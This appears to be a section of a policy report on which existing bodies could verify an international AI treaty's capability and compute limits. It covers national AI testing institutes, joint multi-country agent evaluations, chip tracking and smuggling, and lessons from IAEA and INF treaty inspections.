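No international body yet employs the inspectors, testers and panel members that the model clause would need. The closest existing organisations do parts of the work, usually for one government or with the company's consent.

| Task | Limit | Closest existing body | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model for a forbidden ability | Capability | National AI institutes and the EU AI Office | Access to a rival state's unreleased models |
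| Agree on tests and scoring | Capability | International network of AI institutes | No Chinese member and no common method for testing agents |
| Record new chips and follow them | Compute | Chip makers and export control agencies | Little knowledge of where chips go after the sale |
| Report large training runs | Compute | Cloud companies | Developers that own their data centres |
| Count chips at declared sites and check their use | Compute | None for AI | No staff, budget or legal mandate |
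| Find hidden facilities | Compute | Satellite analysts and intelligence services | Evidence that they can share with a rival |

### The government evaluators

The UK's AISI is the best funded of the national institutes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its American counterpart's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, so AISI's is roughly $80 million. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. It can't compel a developer to hand over a model, so companies decide what it tests and when.

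The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also tests models by agreement, and in May 2026 it reported a total of more than 40 evaluations. Its budget is small for treaty work. Distinguishing a 0.5% success rate from a 1% rate could cost $3 million at the sample clause's maximum price per attempt, so three such tests would use nearly all of its annual budget.

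CAISSI has also had an unstable year. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials will move there. Supporters of the change told ABC News that it could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. China would have a similar worry about any verdict on an American model. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would give the centre a legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish without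 making it neutral.

Companies that cooperate with outside testers still control the testing timetable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer that used the British and American institutes and several private testers. The longest continuous access it gave any of them before release was between two and three weeks.

Since August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models or appoint experts to do so, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover any company that sells such a model in the EU, including Chinese companies. They don't cover AI that a government uses only for military or national security purposes, the use a rival would most want to check.

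The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many work on other parts of AI policy. Hiring more evaluators may be difficult because, as Christoph (2026) warns in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, few people are qualified. Christoph also warns that evaluation methods aren't standardised, so a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore couldn't easily reuse an evaluation written for the AI Office. He suggests a common form listing the model version, the testers' access, their elicitation methods, the statistics and the dangers covered. Rival governments could adopt such a form before they agreed on any limit.

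### Would two countries get the same result?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has worked on this question since November 2024, at first under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They have published three joint tests.

In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) found that small differences in method could greatly affect the results. The second exercise covered several languages, using about 6,000 translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that automated results were roughly comparable across languages,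 with some outliers, and that human reviewers caught errors the automated scoring had missed.

The third is the most relevant to a treaty because it tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the tests of cyberattack. In the cyber tests, two models each attempted 79 tasks from one benchmark, ten times per task, and the institutes varied the settings to see which ones affected the results.

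Doubling the computation allowed per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, though Seah and colleagues caution that stronger models might make better use of it. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a larger effect on one of the two models, whose average score was about 39% lower at the highest temperature than at the lowest. The other model's score barely changed. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, apparently by mistake.) If a treaty let testers choose the temperature, two honest teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

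Faulty test software was a bigger problem. Signs of a fault, such as a missing file or a failed internet connection, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave the wrong name for a file. Some of the affected attempts might have failed anyway, but a country would have good reason to demand a new test if its rival's model had been judged within the limit.

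Singapore ran the exercise's main fraud and leakage tests for everyone, while other members translated tasks and reviewed the outputs, so the exercise mostly didn't check whether separate national teams would reach the same conclusion. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each of the three exercises also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, and Canada wrote analyses of two languages, but there is no record of either running a model. Adan and colleagues note that the reports may omit such runs, or that the members may have agreed to specialise.

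This division of labour is efficient among friendly governments, but a government facing a ban would want to run the test itself. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring. The United States and China would probably each insist on at least that much.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide says that evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but may adapt the prompts and settings to each model if they want to know its full ability. It covers only tests that software can score automatically, and leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and experiments on how much a model helps people.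 Checking a ban on unaided cyberattacks would depend on tests of agents, and checking a ban on helping novices make weapons would depend on experiments with people. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network's members will pay particular attention to agents next.

### Testing a rival's models

China's counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, isn't listed as a member of the network. The network's members also have interests beyond science. CAISI (2026) said it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

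The United States can already test some Chinese models without China's help. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek models, whose weights anyone can download, and concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. Chinese evaluators can do the same with American models that have public weights. But neither side can examine the other's secret models this way, and each can dismiss an unwelcome result as propaganda.

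### Who could keep track of chips?

Chip makers know how many chips they have produced and who first bought them. Nvidia has developed optional software that lets data-centre owners see where their chips are. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100s already contain counters that record the operations they perform. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, though, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. They would help an honest company report its compute but wouldn't stop a state that wanted to cheat.

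Cloud companies could check that developers have reported large training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the cloud company confirms the notification before providing the chips. The board compares this to airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking customers' identities. The system would work less well for a developer with its own data centres, and hardly at all if the government controlled the cloud company and wanted to hide the run.

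Data-centre engineers know how to measure power use and trace network cables, and there are far more of them than specialists in dangerous AI abilities. Most of these engineers work for the companies that inspectors would visit, but a treaty body could hire others from elsewhere. Satellite analysts and intelligence services would look for undeclared sites. Their governments often can't publish the evidence without revealing how they got it, so an inspectorate would need the right to inspect suspicious sites.

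### What chip smuggling shows about tracking

American export controls are the largest attempt so far to keep AI chips from particular users. They rely on licences and buyers' declarations. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to confirm who uses a chip after the sale or to detect its diversion through another country.

Smugglers have taken advantage of this. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s over about seven months, replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough for five hidden sites with 1,000 chips each.

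Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The network exposed in December would account for less than 4% of the middle estimate.

Another case suggests that inspections can fail too. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that a group had set out thousands of dummy servers for auditors to see after sending the real ones to China. Inspectors who only counted boxes and read labels would have missed this. To detect it, inspectors would need to choose chips at random, switch them on and have them run a set calculation. If 5% of the chips at a site were missing or fake, checking 59 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

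This record is a poor guide to how well a treaty register would work, because China never agreed to the controls. Under a treaty, the receiving country would have to declare its chips and admit inspectors, who could return to recheck them. But the smuggling cases show that a register of sales alone would miss many chips.

### Nuclear inspectors as a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked nuclear material since the 1960s. Governments declare how much they have at each site and report any changes. Inspectors compare the declarations with the operator's records, count and weigh the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. For material that could go straight into a weapon, they aim to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within about a month.

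A chip inspectorate would need a similar target. If 1,000 H100s went missing, they could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so monthly visits would barely be frequent enough. Ansari argues that equipment left at the sites doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell if someone has tampered with it. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

The number of data centres to inspect looks manageable. The highest estimate of those above 10 MW was 1,325, and the IAEA covers more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations on a regular safeguards budget of roughly €150 million a year, or about €115,000 each. Chips would be harder to inspect than uranium in one respect, because samples can show how enriched uranium is, but an ordinary chip keeps no reliable record of what it has computed.

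Both sides also have to accept the inspectors. States can reject individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced from working there. An AI agreement should limit this right, since a party could otherwise remove the few inspectors who understood its data centres.

### Which gap could close faster?

If China agreed to verification of compute limits and capability limits at the same time, inspectors would probably be counting chips well before the two sides trusted each other's test results.

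The best evidence of how quickly a new inspectorate could work is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles. The United States set up an inspection agency the following month. Inspections began on 1 July 1988, and American teams visited about 130 Soviet sites in two months. At that pace, inspectors could visit every data centre above 10 MW in five to 20 months. They would need some training in the hardware, but they could count it without new science. Checking what the chips compute would take longer because several of the methods still need research, so at first the inspectorate could enforce only a high cap.

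The evaluators have a big head start because their institutes already exist and cooperate. Yet after almost two years, ten friendly governments had published common guidance only for automated tests. Admitting China would not solve the remaining technical problems, and it would make members more cautious about sharing their knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons.

Joint testing could still begin first, because governments would have to agree to much less. American and Chinese evaluators could each test the same downloadable model on an agreed set of harmless tasks, then compare scores. Neither government would have to reveal a secret model or open a data centre to inspectors. If the scores differed, the evaluators could exchange settings and records to look for the cause. So far, the network's members have done this mainly among themselves.
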